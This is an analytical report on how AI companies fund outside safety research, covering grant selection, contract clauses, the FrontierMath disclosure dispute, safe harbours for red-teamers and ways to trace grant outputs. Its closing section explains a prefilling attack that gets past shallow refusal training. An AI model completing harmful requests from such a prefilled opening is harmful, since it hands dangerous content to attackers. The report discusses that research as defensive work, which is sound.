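The call allows a study that might find teenagers better off without chatbots. It covers AI's potential impacts on their lives, and OpenAI counts guidance for regulators as a useful result. But OpenAI gives no weights for its criteria, so it is unclear how such a study would score. Suppose each criterion is worth ten points. A study of whether teenagers should use chatbots might get ten for independence and three for complementarity, while a study of the "quiet hours" feature in ChatGPT for Teens might get seven and ten. If they tie on everything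 else, the quiet hours study wins by 17 points to 13, even if reviewers have no preference for studies of ChatGPT. These scores are invented, but a reviewer could defend each of them in good faith.

The preference for ChatGPT would be easier to defend if OpenAI also offered data about ChatGPT. In the teen call, OpenAI does not mention access to the usage records that Matias and Epps accuse it of holding back. Research teams therefore have to recruit teenagers themselves and study the conversations those teenagers remember or agree to share. Once they have done that, they could ask about several chatbots with little extra effort. OpenAI could meet its legitimate aim by preferring studies that compare ChatGPT with at least one rival.

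SmarterArticles is less convincing when it argues from the timetable that studies will be short. Grantees notified in November must send an interim update in the first quarter of 2027, and SmarterArticles notes that ethics approval could take up half of that time. But OpenAI requires the update only to report progress, with early findings "where appropriate", and applicants set their own completion dates. OpenAI's stated preference for evidence that can inform policy in the near or medium term is a better reason to expect short studies.

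Rules on overheads, the indirect costs an institution charges for buildings and administration, may also affect who applies. OpenAI let institutions follow their own policies on these costs in the mental health programme, but caps them at 10% of the grant in the teen programme. A university that normally charges more has to make up the difference, which is easier for a rich university.

No public list of winners had been found by mid-November 2026, but OpenAI had promised only to notify successful applicants by the 13th. On 12 November, OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children's safety* announced a separate $2 million for an outside research network and did not mention the teen grants. A list of winners would let readers check how many projects study only ChatGPT, how many compare it with other products, and whether any looks at teenagers who stop using chatbots.

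### How many applicants get funded

All the programmes with known figures turned down more than nine applicants in ten.

| Programme | Applications | Awards | Share funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI cybersecurity grants, to March 2025 | Over 1,000 | 28 | Under 3% |
| OpenAI policy grants, 2026 | Over 400 | 14 | Under 4% |
| Alignment Project, first round | Over 800 | 60 | Under 8% |
| OpenAI mental health grants | Over 1,000 | No public figure found | Unknown |
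| AI Safety Fund, second round | Over 100 | No confirmed figure | Unknown |
| OpenAI teen development grants | No public figure found | No public figure found | Unknown |

OpenAI hasn't said how many mental health grants it is making, only that it has notified the applicants it is funding. If it spent the full $2 million and every project got the $100,000 maximum, it funded 20 projects, or about 2% of entries. If the average grant was $50,000, it funded 40, or about 4%. The true number could be lower, since OpenAI offered "up to $2 million" and may spend less.

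Without a list of recipients, outsiders can't look for the papers and datasets that the grants paid for or ask whether the winners had earlier ties to the company. OpenAI has named recipients in other programs, including all 14 policy winners, and its *Advancing youth safety and wellbeing in EMEA* announced the first recipients of a youth grant covering Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

The percentages don't show which programmes are more demanding, because OpenAI's cybersecurity figure covers nearly two years of applications, while the Alignment Project's covers one round with a short opening form. An easy form attracts more people, including some with weak proposals, which lowers the share funded without making the programme more selective among serious applicants. For the Alignment Project, the UK AI Security Institute received applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted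 101 and funded 60 of those, so a team that reached the second stage had a better than even chance of funding.

### What applying costs

Applicants pay for this competition with their time. Suppose that 1,000 people each spend 10 hours on an application and that an hour of their time is worth $50. Then:

cost of applying = 1,000 × 10 × $50 = $500,000

If 1,000 applicants compete for $2 million and each spends $500 worth of time applying, their time is worth $500,000, a quarter of the funding. The $500 figure rests on assumed hours and an assumed wage, chosen to resemble OpenAI's mental health call. If 40 applicants win, the other 960 have spent $480,000 worth of time. That time isn't all wasted, since a rejected proposal may find another funder and writing it may improve the idea, but researchers could have spent much of it on research.

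Small awards are the least likely to be worth the time spent applying. An applicant who spends $500 worth of time for a 4% chance of winning needs an award of at least $12,500 to break even on average ($500 ÷ 0.04). Someone who asks for $5,000, the smallest grant in the mental health programme, can expect $200 on average. Even a winner can't count the award as payment for that time, because the money has to pay for the project.

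Longer applications make this worse even when more money is available. If 1,000 teams applied for the teen grants and each spent 30 hours on the proposal, budget and ethics statement, their time would be worth $1.5 million. That is 30% of the $5 million on offer, compared with 25% in the mental health example.

Reviewing applications takes funders time too. If two reviewers each spend half an hour on each of 1,000 applications, the work takes 1,000 hours in total. OpenAI allowed 27 days between the deadline for its mental health grants and the date by which it had promised answers. Reviewing 1,000 applications at that pace would have taken six or seven people working full-time over Christmas, unless most of the applications came in early. Companies therefore have an incentive to read quickly and to use their own staff, who are available at short notice.

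Anthropic describes the same burden in a programme outside safety. In *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026), it says it found many small grants hard to manage at once. The $200 million fund will not directly support anything below $1 million, and it accepts proposals only from institutions. These rules reduce the number of applications to read, but they also exclude independent researchers who need only $20,000.

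### Better ways to choose

The easiest improvement is to add a short first form, so that most unsuccessful applicants never write a full proposal. If the same 1,000 applicants each spent two hours on a first form, and only the best 100 were asked for the full 10-hour proposal, they would spend 3,000 hours in total instead of 10,000, and the cost would fall from $500,000 to $150,000.

Applicants to the Alignment Project write up to 500 words on the problem and their approach, 500 on deliverables and timing, and 200 on the budget, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. They also list up to five earlier outputs. Reviewers consider whether the idea is relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team can deliver it with the resources requested.

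The institute then assigns each shortlisted team a research sponsor, an expert who works with the team for about four weeks to improve its proposal. A separate panel assesses the proposals, so sponsors do not score work they helped write. The project's funders may also score proposals by their own criteria. Sponsors can help a team with a good idea improve a poor first draft, which benefits people new to the field, but they can also steer the proposal towards what the institute already prefers.

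Short application forms can lead to hasty rejections. The institute allowed one week between the first deadline and the first decisions. With more than 800 applications of up to 1,200 words each, reviewers could have had nearly a million words to read. Reviewers under that pressure may favor famous names and familiar topics. Funders can reduce this risk by allowing more time, or by letting a single enthusiastic reviewer advance a proposal to the next stage.

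Anthropic also used two stages for its wellbeing grants. Vota (2026), in *$5 Million to Test If AI Chatbots Fail Users in Crisis*, puts the typical grant at $500,000 to $1.5 million, enough for only three to ten teams, so asking everyone for a full proposal would have wasted much effort. Anthropic told applicants that a good test should define a pass and a fail, involve clinicians, use realistic long conversations, catch needless refusals as well as harmful answers, and have any automatic scoring checked against human experts. This advice saves applicants from guessing, and most of it is sound. But it also limits the programme to measuring how models respond, so a team that wants to follow users for a year would need other funding.

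Outside reviewers address the conflict of interest more directly. In another grant programme, the UK AI Security Institute received over 300 applications and had two public research funders lead the evaluation. More than 150 external reviewers cut the field to 82, an expert panel assessed those for merit and potential impact, and the institute chose the final 20. A company could copy this and keep the final decision, as long as it had to choose from a list that outsiders had drawn up and explain any departure from their ranking.

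External review costs more and takes longer, and in a small field the reviewers often know the applicants. Tiny Blue Dot, which gives grants to medical schools, universities and research nonprofits, tries to limit favouritism by sending full proposals to external reviewers without the applicants' names. It asks for a letter of intent first and makes the final selection partly at random. Hiding names makes it hard to judge team expertise, which is a criterion for both OpenAI's teen call and the Alignment Project. A funder could have outsiders judge the idea without names and check afterwards whether the team can carry it out.

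Published scores would show outsiders how reviewers applied the criteria. For the teen grants, OpenAI could publish the average score on each criterion for funded projects and for the best rejected ones. If winners scored much higher on complementarity but no higher on independence, that would support the worrying reading of the call. If the two groups differed mainly in rigour and feasibility, the innocent reading would be more plausible. Averages would not embarrass individual applicants, though with only five or six winners OpenAI might have to combine some figures. Scores won't help if reviewers decide first and fill them in afterwards, so the company should fix and publish the weights before applications open.

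Funders can also make their topic lists more open, or at least be candid about which topics they prefer. Open Philanthropy (2025), a charitable funder, described 21 areas of technical safety research, starring its favourites and marking others with a dagger to warn applicants of a high bar. The funder still steers the field, but researchers with a dagger topic know they face that bar before they spend a week on a proposal. Anthropic's economic fund likewise says that it is more likely to back projects on its five priorities but will consider ambitious ones outside them. Inviting other topics achieves little if reviewers reward only the listed ones, so funders should report how many unlisted projects they supported.

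The teen call's ten criteria do not include whether the work would go ahead without the money. OpenAI asks applicants to list other committed funding but does not say how reviewers should use the answer. For its Challenge Fund, the UK AI Security Institute explicitly asks for research that would not otherwise happen. Applicants have a strong incentive to say this of their own work, but a reviewer who sees the rest of the budget can at least test the claim.

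These remedies suit large awards better than small ones. A company giving each project $5,000 or $10,000 would do better with a one-page form, a quick decision and no second stage, because the time applicants spend on anything more elaborate could be worth more than the grant. If the company can't manage that many awards itself, it can give all the money to an outside organisation to make the small grants on its behalf. Anthropic is considering a version of this for its economic fund, where it wants partners that could scale up a programme of small pilots.

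## Setting terms that protect the recipient's independence

The grant agreement determines whether the company can block publication of unwelcome results or withdraw funding because of them. Even if the company never uses these powers, they can influence the work, because a researcher who fears losing a grant may tone down a finding without being asked.

### A grant agreement, clause by clause

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Grant Program terms* (2023) take effect when someone submits a proposal, so applicants accept them before they know whether they will be funded. Applicants keep all the intellectual property in their proposal. The terms do not mention the data, software or papers the project produces, so OpenAI acquires no claim to them. A careful recipient would still want that in writing.

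Owning a proposal also doesn't stop OpenAI from using the idea. Applicants acknowledge in the *Cybersecurity Grant Program application* that the company may develop or fund a similar or identical project itself. A company with its own security researchers needs some such protection because it will often have had the same idea already. An applicant who wants credit for an unusual idea could post a dated summary of it before applying.

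The terms contain no clause on publication and give OpenAI no right to read drafts, so recipients are currently free to publish. OpenAI says on the application form that it will favour projects with a clear plan for sharing the results. However, it may change the terms at any time by posting a new version on its website, and recipients are responsible for checking. Any other amendment must be signed by both parties.

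OpenAI's other programmes handle reporting and publication differently.

| Programme | Reports to OpenAI | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity grants, 2023 | No schedule in the terms | Applicants must explain how they will share results |
| Alignment grants, 2023 | A brief email every quarter | Expected at the end of the grant |
| Teen development grants, 2026 | An update in early 2027, then a final report | Strongly encouraged but not required |

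The alignment arrangement is the best of the three for the public. OpenAI asks for little paperwork and expects recipients to make their results available. It also planned to invite recipients to office hours and a Slack group with its researchers, which could improve the work but also make it harder for recipients to criticise people who have helped them.

For the teen grants, OpenAI requires a final report on the methods, results, limitations and any recommendations the findings support, whether or not the researcher publishes anything. A team that found that ChatGPT made lonely teenagers lonelier would be free to publish, but it could also leave the finding in a report that only OpenAI reads, perhaps to protect its chances of another grant. Other results will stay unpublished for ordinary reasons, such as a journal's lack of interest. OpenAI could address both problems by posting every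 final report on a fixed date. Separately, OpenAI may ask winners to sign another agreement, so applicants do not know all the terms when they apply.

A company may reasonably want to see a paper before publication so that it can correct mistakes about its product and have time to fix any security flaw the paper describes. These reasons justify a chance to comment and a limited delay, but not a right of approval. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, sent the companies a draft of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) one week before the planned publication date and told them that this was a notice, not a request for approval. It then made minor corrections and added some information in response to their comments.

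Even so, METR removed some supporting details from the report without marking every removal. It also gave companies a "silent exit option", which it acknowledges was partly because it needed good relations with them. If companies can leave quietly, readers may see results only from those content to stay. A grant recipient who agrees to remove confidential material should therefore keep the right to tell readers that something is missing.

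OpenAI's publicity clause matters less, but it favors the company. OpenAI may use a recipient's name, website and project title in promotional material, with a brief description of the work. Recipients may use OpenAI's name only to mention their award, unless the company approves another use in writing. Taken literally, this would stop a researcher from naming OpenAI in a paper as the maker of a faulty model. OpenAI probably meant only to prevent recipients from implying that it endorses them, and an exception for research publications would fix this.

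The termination clause is more dangerous. OpenAI may end a recipient's participation immediately for a serious breach of the terms, to comply with the law, or if it decides that the participation exposes it "or anyone else to risk of liability or harm". A funder needs a way to stop someone who is about to release working malware, but OpenAI could also use this last ground against a sound paper showing that a model helps criminals, because the paper might expose it to lawsuits and OpenAI decides what counts as a risk of liability. Recipients get no notice period and no appeal, and the terms make no provision for paying an assistant they have already hired.

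The financial risks are uneven too. OpenAI's total liability for direct losses it causes to someone with a $10,000 grant is capped at $10,000. The recipient, however, promises to cover, without limit, claims against OpenAI over any infringement of other people's rights connected with the proposal or with taking part. A university's lawyers can negotiate a cap, but an independent researcher may not notice the clause.

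Recipients must tell OpenAI about their earlier research and other funding. The terms do not require either party to disclose the grant publicly, although recipients may.

### FrontierMath and the cost of secrecy

Epoch AI, a research organisation, learned how harmful a restriction on disclosure can be through FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI systems. The benchmark measures ability rather than safety, and OpenAI paid for it as a commission, not a grant, but a safety grant could go wrong in the same way.

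OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. It could see all the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to 50 that Epoch was setting aside. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's role. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but received permission only shortly before 20 December, when OpenAI announced its o3 model. Epoch then added a sentence to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support, but did not explain that OpenAI owned the problems or could read the answers.

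OpenAI said o3 had solved just over 25% of the problems. Fortune (2025) reported that earlier models had solved less than 2%. Readers who thought the problems were secret had no reason to ask whether OpenAI had an advantage over its competitors.

Many of the mathematicians did not know either. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a LessWrong post by a project contractor who complained about the secrecy, describes how, to keep the problems private, they signed non-disclosure agreements and avoided emailing problems or working on them in common online tools. The post's author believes that most contractors expected only Epoch to hold the problems and run the tests. Epoch had told some of them that an AI company was paying, but not which one.

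Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologized in a reply to the post and wrote that the contract had "specifically prevented" Epoch from disclosing the source of the money and OpenAI's access to the data. Epoch later said that the agreement did not stop it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Both accounts can be true if the contract kept only OpenAI's name confidential. In that case, the contract kept the public from learning who was paying, but Epoch could have warned its own contributors and mostly failed to.

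Epoch was also still preparing a technical safeguard, the reserved problems that Besiroglu described as a way to check OpenAI's results independently. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI's score but said that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on those problems, according to The Decoder.

OpenAI had promised not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally. Commenters on the post pointed out that a company that can run a test as often as it likes could also try it on many experimental models and keep the designs that do best. Its models would then improve at the test without training on the problems. Epoch's critics offered no proof that OpenAI did this, but outsiders could not rule it out.

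Epoch has since promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they start, and to tell the public without being asked. It also contacted the mathematicians individually. These changes fix the secrecy, but OpenAI still has access that its competitors lack, because it owns the problems and Epoch needs its written permission to share them with anyone else. Epoch can still test any company's models on the problems and publish the scores.

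Disclosure in November would have let mathematicians decline the work and readers treat the o3 score with caution. It might also have helped OpenAI, because the hidden contract drew attention away from an impressive result. Researchers should refuse any clause that requires the funder's permission to disclose who funded the work.

### When safety tests break the rules

A good contract may not protect a researcher if the company suspends their account. Every large AI company has a usage policy that restricts what people may ask its models to do. The terms of service make that policy binding, and the company can enforce it by closing accounts or going to court.

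Safety researchers often have to break a company's usage policy to do their work. To test whether someone could talk a model into explaining how to make a poison, a researcher has to ask in many different ways. A criminal would do the same, and the company's monitoring systems are designed to detect this pattern. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's standing credit programme exempts recipients from the usage policy, so a researcher who receives free credits to study misuse can lose their account for doing that research.

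*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers working in the public interest had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. It withholds most details to protect the people involved. The one case it names is that of an artist who showed that Midjourney's image generator could reproduce copyrighted work. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. Such suspensions can cost hundreds of dollars in lost fees, and a banned user can't easily open a new account because the company may block the same credit card and email address.

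The threat of suspension may affect more research than the suspensions themselves. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who picked milder attacks to study, or who shared serious findings only with close contacts. Some preferred to test Meta's Llama models, which they could download and run without an account. This evidence comes from informal conversations among the paper's contributors and their colleagues, so it can't show how common these choices are. It also leaves out anyone the rules had deterred from safety research altogether.

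Longpre and colleagues propose that companies offer a safe harbour, a promise not to punish people who test a system in good faith within stated rules. The legal half would be a promise not to sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, or under the part of US copyright law that forbids getting round technical locks. The company would also waive any of its own terms that prohibit the research. This would not protect researchers from criminal charges, which a company can't waive.

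The technical half protects researchers' accounts. The company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers, give them a transparent appeal and restore any account it had wrongly suspended. It would also promise not to restrict research because the results might hurt its interests. In return, researchers would stick to the systems the rules cover, respect other people's data, report faults promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

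In early 2024, Anthropic and Meta already offered safe harbours for ordinary security research, but they reserved the right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues think this condition defeats the purpose of a safe harbour, and they are right, because the researcher who most needs protection is one whose findings have annoyed the company.

Companies have serious reasons to keep enforcing their terms. A criminal can claim to be a researcher, and checking every claim takes staff. Wider access also puts trade secrets and private data at greater risk. Longpre and colleagues answer that the protection they propose would depend on what people did, so someone who misused a model would not qualify. That works well for lawsuits, where a court examines conduct afterwards, but less well for accounts, where the company has to decide whether to block a dangerous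 request as it arrives and cannot take back an answer later. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the trade-off between access and misuse needs more empirical study.

They suggest two ways to identify researchers in advance. Universities or other trusted bodies could vet people and give them access, and would be responsible for any misuse. Or researchers could register their plans with the company, listing the account, the people, the dates and the forbidden topics they meant to explore. If monitoring flagged the account, staff would compare its activity with the plan before acting. A researcher who still lost access could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, with a decision in about 30 days. Both systems favour people at recognised institutions, so independent researchers might remain unprotected.

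A company already has most of this information about its own grant recipients. It has read the proposal and checked the team, and if it gave credits, it knows which account they will use. The difficulty of telling researchers from criminals is therefore a poor reason to deny protection to people it has chosen to fund. A company could list the permitted tests in the grant agreement, tell its enforcement staff about them and keep a few extreme requests off limits. OpenAI excludes research on attack methods from its cybersecurity grants, so its list of permitted tests could be short.

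Companies have adopted only parts of the proposal. OpenAI extended its legal safe harbour to "academic model safety research" in January 2024, after seeing a draft of the paper, though exactly what this covered remained unclear. Cohere, a smaller developer, already allowed adversarial testing if researchers reported the harmful outputs. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre then took the idea to US policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024), pointing out that Congress encouraged protection for security research but not yet for AI safety research. A year after the original proposal, no major developer offered comprehensive protection, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025).

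In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that runs bug bounties for other firms, published standard wording that any organisation can use to authorise good-faith AI testing. CyberScoop reported that it covers safety and other unintended behaviour as well as conventional security flaws. The wording protects researchers only on systems whose owners adopt it, and no large AI developer is known to have done so. A company's general statement of support for outside research may therefore not cover a grant recipient's account.

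### Putting distance between the company and the researcher

Some pressures come from the relationship rather than the terms of the grant. When OpenAI runs a programme itself, as it does with the teen grants, it chooses the recipients, controls their API access, reads their reports and decides whether to fund them again. Even an agreement that prevents OpenAI from blocking a paper or cancelling a grant halfway through can't require it to fund a second study by people whose first one embarrassed it.

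A pooled fund gives each company less power over recipients. While the Meridian Institute ran the AI Safety Fund, a company that disliked a recipient's work would probably have had to persuade both Meridian and the fund's other backers before the recipient faced any consequences. Some of those backers were charities with no AI product to defend. Recipients could still expect trouble over research that all the companies disliked, such as work supporting stricter rules for every developer.

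That problem became more serious when the Frontier Model Forum took over the fund from Meridian in June 2025. The fund had called for proposals under Meridian in late 2024, and in December 2025 the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 recipients, who share more than $5 million. It is unclear whether Meridian or the Forum made the final choice. The Forum now plans to spend the remaining money on "narrowly-scoped" projects that address urgent obstacles in safety and security research, which gives the companies' own association more control over the topics.

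The change came about because Meridian closed and somebody had to manage the money, and nothing suggests that the companies engineered it. But the fund's independence depended on one small organisation surviving, and the backers could have replaced it with another outside body. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, proposes that AI companies pool money for outside assessments and that the Forum get the fund started. For the same reason, such a fund would need an administrator from the beginning, with a successor already named.

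The Alignment Project keeps companies further from the selection of projects. The UK AI Security Institute runs that process, and OpenAI's £5.6 million is only about a fifth of the fund. OpenAI says its money does not influence the selection, and the timing supports this. Reviewers had already vetted the projects when the company joined, so it could hardly have written the round's topic list. Its contribution allowed the fund to support more of those projects.

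A later round offers less protection of that kind. Funders may score proposals by their own criteria, and officials who want OpenAI to contribute again have a reason to avoid topics that would offend it. If OpenAI left, the fund would have to replace a fifth of its money or support fewer projects. The institute is also part of a government that wants good relations with AI companies. Still, unlike the recipient of a direct grant, a recipient who has a problem with OpenAI can turn to other backers and an official sponsor.

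Researchers who aren't funded directly by an AI company are still subject to its usage policy when they use its API. This includes Alignment Project recipients who use API credits, which the UK AI Security Institute can offer them. A fund could negotiate an exemption for all its recipients at once, and it would have far more bargaining power than one university team.

Longer commitments would help under all three arrangements. A company that promises a fund three years of money cannot withhold the next payment because of one awkward paper. Researchers would still have to consider whether the company would renew the funding after that, but they could complete and publish a substantial study before then.

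### Why evaluators take credits but refuse cash

Organisations that assess AI companies have to decide whether to accept anything from them. METR takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations that employees of the leading companies make or direct. It is funded mainly by donations from foundations and individuals, with some public money, including a contract with the European AI Office. It does accept a significant amount of free model use for its evaluations, research and engineering, which companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have provided.

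METR used to be less strict. Barnes wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as the donors were not senior decision-makers and the gifts made up less than half of its funding. The tighter rule makes fundraising harder, since many people with money and an interest in METR's work are employees of AI companies. METR also competes for staff with those companies, which pay very high salaries.

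Refusing cash while accepting credits makes some sense. Credits cannot pay salaries, so METR's staff would keep their jobs if a company withdrew its credits. METR also needs to use the models to test them, and paying the list price would give donors' money to the companies it assesses. But Barnes listed free access among METR's conflicting incentives. A company's control over access could matter more than a cash grant would, because METR could look for another donor but has no other source for OpenAI's unreleased models.

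Written commitments on access would reduce this dependence. METR said in an earlier statement, quoted in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, that it wanted formal arrangements with companies but did not yet have them. It now promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its assessments. Disclosure has limits, since METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) lists relationships with AI companies and funding among the matters it may classify as confidential. An evaluator can have good reasons to keep a company's secrets, but it should disclose whether it receives free access and roughly what that access is worth.

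Other organisations have set different limits. Apollo Research, which also evaluates advanced models, accepted a grant from the AI Safety Fund, whose contributors include several companies that make those models. Epoch took a commission directly from OpenAI. Accepting such money doesn't make an organisation's findings wrong, and a strict rule like METR's would leave many smaller groups without enough money to work. But groups that take company money have a greater need for terms that protect their independence.

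### Clauses to ask for

Someone who receives $1,000 in credits will rarely get to negotiate. The best they can do is to describe their planned tests to the company, ask whether the usage policy allows them, and keep the answer. Recipients of larger grants should ask for the following:

- **Publication:** The recipient may publish any result without approval. The final report becomes public on a fixed date, even if no paper appears.
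- **Advance review:** The funder has two weeks to comment on errors and confidential information. It may ask for a longer delay, of up to 90 days, only to fix a security fault.
- **Disclosure:** From the first day, both parties may reveal who is paying, how much, and who can see the data.
- **Ownership:** The recipient owns the results. Any promise by the company not to train or tune its models on the data is in writing.
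- **Testing:** The company authorises the tests in the proposal and will not sue over them. Before it closes an account permanently, it gives reasons and allows an appeal to someone outside the company.
- **Termination:** The funder may end the grant only for a serious breach, a legal requirement or a specific danger to other people, and it pays for commitments already made. Legal or commercial risk from the findings does not count as a reason.
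- **Publicity:** The recipient may name the company and its models in any research output.
- **Changes:** New terms apply only if both parties sign them. If an independent administrator closes, another independent body takes its place.

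## Tracing what the safety grants produced

A company that gets a final report from every grantee can see what its money paid for. Outsiders have to work this out from other sources, and how hard that is depends mostly on whether the funder publishes a list of its awards. *NSF-SciFy* (2025) extracts scientific claims from the US National Science Foundation's public award database. *Funding the Frontier* (2025) presents a tool that links public grants to patents, policy documents, clinical trials and news reports. Users can select grants by year, size or agency and compare their figures with those for an average grant.

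AI companies rarely publish a full list of the researchers they fund. OpenAI named all 14 winners of its policy grants, but no full list of the researchers who shared its $10 million of alignment grants appears to be public. Anyone who wants to know what those grants produced has to start with published papers and find out which ones the grants funded.

### How to trace a grant

Most research papers end with acknowledgements that name the funders, so the first step is to search for the grant there. The search has to cover the full text, because funders almost never appear in the abstract. It also has to allow for different wordings. Support from OpenAI's alignment programme is called a "Superalignment Fast Grant" in one paper and "an OpenAI Superalignment grant" in another. Researchers who received free model use may thank OpenAI for "API credits" or "OpenAI Research Credits", and a search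 only for the name of OpenAI's Researcher Access Program would miss both.

Public grants are easier to find because they have numbers. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), a paper discussed below, lists the numbers of two NSF grants in its acknowledgements, and anyone can look those up. It also thanks OpenAI for credits but gives no award number or programme name, so readers can't tell which call the credits came from, when OpenAI awarded them or how much they were worth. A company could solve this at almost no cost by numbering its awards and asking recipients to quote the number.

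The second step is to collect recipients' names from other sources, such as universities, which often announce the grants they win. An announcement usually gives the lead researcher and the planned topic, and sometimes the amount. The tracer can then search the recipients' later publications for work that both covers the topic and acknowledges the grant. In a paper with many authors, the acknowledgements may list a grant's holder only by initials, which the tracer has to match to the author list.

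The next step is to judge how strong the link is between the grant and the paper. It is strong if the researchers credit the grant, the paper answers the question they proposed, and the work began after the award. If only the researcher's name and the topic match, the link is a guess, because a specialist in interpretability would probably have published on interpretability without the grant.

The last step is to find out whether anyone has used the result. Linked code should run, and datasets should be available for download. Citations need to be read as well as counted, because a count includes both papers that mention the work in a single sentence of background and papers that rerun its test or build on its method.

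### What the search misses

Some of the papers the search finds will be irrelevant. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025) and *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026) both acknowledge OpenAI's research credits, but they are about how scientists use AI models, not about safety. Their funding paragraphs are also nearly identical, and both list money from Microsoft, Open Philanthropy and the Sloan Foundation, which suggests that the same support served both papers. If so, counting papers would overstate the number of awards.

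Other outputs are never found. Some researchers forget to thank a funder, particularly for a few hundred dollars of credits, and others publish software or a blog post with no acknowledgements. A failed project may produce only a report to the company. Tests for dangerous knowledge may stay private because publishing the questions would let developers train models on them and might help the people the tests are meant to guard against.

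A tracer who has searched in two different ways can estimate how much both have missed. Ecologists use the same method to count animals, by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Let A be the number of papers found through acknowledgements, B the number found through recipients' names, and M the number found both ways. The estimated total is:

total = A × B ÷ M

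Suppose the acknowledgement search finds 20 papers, the name search finds 15, and 10 are in both. Together the searches have found 25 papers, and the formula estimates a total of 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30, so about five are missing. The formula assumes that a paper found by one search is no more likely to be found by the other. That is doubtful, since well-known researchers at large universities are easier to find with either search. More than five papers are therefore probably missing, and the formula can't count outputs that neither search could ever reach.

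A tracer should also distinguish three results. "No output found" means that someone searched and found nothing, and it should come with a description of the search. "No output" is a much stronger claim, which usually only the recipient or the funder can confirm. "Not searched" means that no one has looked yet.

### OpenAI's alignment grants

OpenAI's December 2023 call is a good test of the method because the programme was large and is old enough to have produced results. The best figure for the number of awards is 50 out of 2,700 proposals, from *UVA Professor Receives OpenAI Grant to Inform Next-Generation AI Systems* by the University of Virginia, a recipient's employer. That is 1.9%, consistent with the acceptance rate of "below 2%" in the University of Oxford's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024).

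If OpenAI spent the whole $10 million on 50 projects, the average award was $200,000. Yu Meng, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, received that amount. He planned to study how to train models on incomplete, ambiguous or inconsistently labelled data, how training should change as human knowledge changes, and whether AI-generated training data works as well as data from people. The Oxford grant went to a team led by Philip Torr and Christian Schroeder de Witt to fund Constantin Venhoff's doctoral research on the internal reasoning of language models.

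Acknowledgements point to two more awards, one held by Xiangyu Qi and Ashwinee Panda at Princeton and one by a researcher who also had support from Stanford. That makes four of the 50, or 8%, found in a handful of searches, and a longer search would probably find others. The four are also weak evidence of who the typical recipient was, because all have university ties, while the programme was also open to nonprofits and individuals, and those don't have press offices that announce grants.

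It is unclear how much of the money came from OpenAI and how much from its partner, Eric Schmidt. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* claims, without giving evidence, that at least half came from Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic organisation. If this is right, OpenAI's own pledges for outside safety work since 2023 total at most $22.5 million, rather than the combined $27.5 million for its programmes.

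OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which had sponsored the grants, in May 2024, five months after announcing the programme. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had both contributed to the post that launched the grants, left the company that month.

At least some of the funding seems to have continued after the team had gone. Oxford announced its award six months later, on 13 November 2024, and described the research as still to come. Universities can take months to announce a grant, so OpenAI may have chosen the project before May, but Oxford clearly still expected the grant to pay for the research.

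OpenAI planned a Slack group and office hours for grant recipients. It is unclear what became of the Slack group, and there is no public account of whether the office hours took place. A researcher can finish a project without this support, but losing it would have most affected people new to alignment, whom the programme set out to attract. OpenAI also hoped to continue its student fellowship beyond the first year if things went well, but no second round has come to light.

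OpenAI could find out what the 50 projects produced much more easily than anyone else. If someone kept the recipients' quarterly progress emails after the team broke up, OpenAI could compile a list of awards and papers in a few days.

### A weakness in how models learn to refuse

The clearest output traced to the programme is Qi, Panda and colleagues' *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). The paper examines why people can so easily get round a language model's safety training.

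A model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before. When a model refuses a harmful request, it usually opens with words such as "I cannot", which make a refusal by far the most likely continuation. Safety training can therefore appear to succeed by changing only the opening. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first few words of the answer, such as "Sure, here are the steps". The model then has to continue from an opening that its safety training never covered, and it may give the steps.

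Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained models with the same models before safety training, token by token, and found that the training had mostly changed the first few tokens. When they prefilled the start of a harmful answer, the share of harmful completions rose from near zero to over half. To fix this, they trained a model on answers that begin harmfully and switch to a refusal partway through, which made it much more resistant to prefilling.

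The researchers ran these tests on Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma rather than an OpenAI model, because comparing a model before and after safety training takes access that OpenAI doesn't offer for its commercial models. API credits would have been of little use, so only a cash grant could support the work. OpenAI therefore paid for a study of its rivals' products. The result didn't single out OpenAI, but it was unwelcome news for every developer because the whole industry trained its models to refuse in similar ways.

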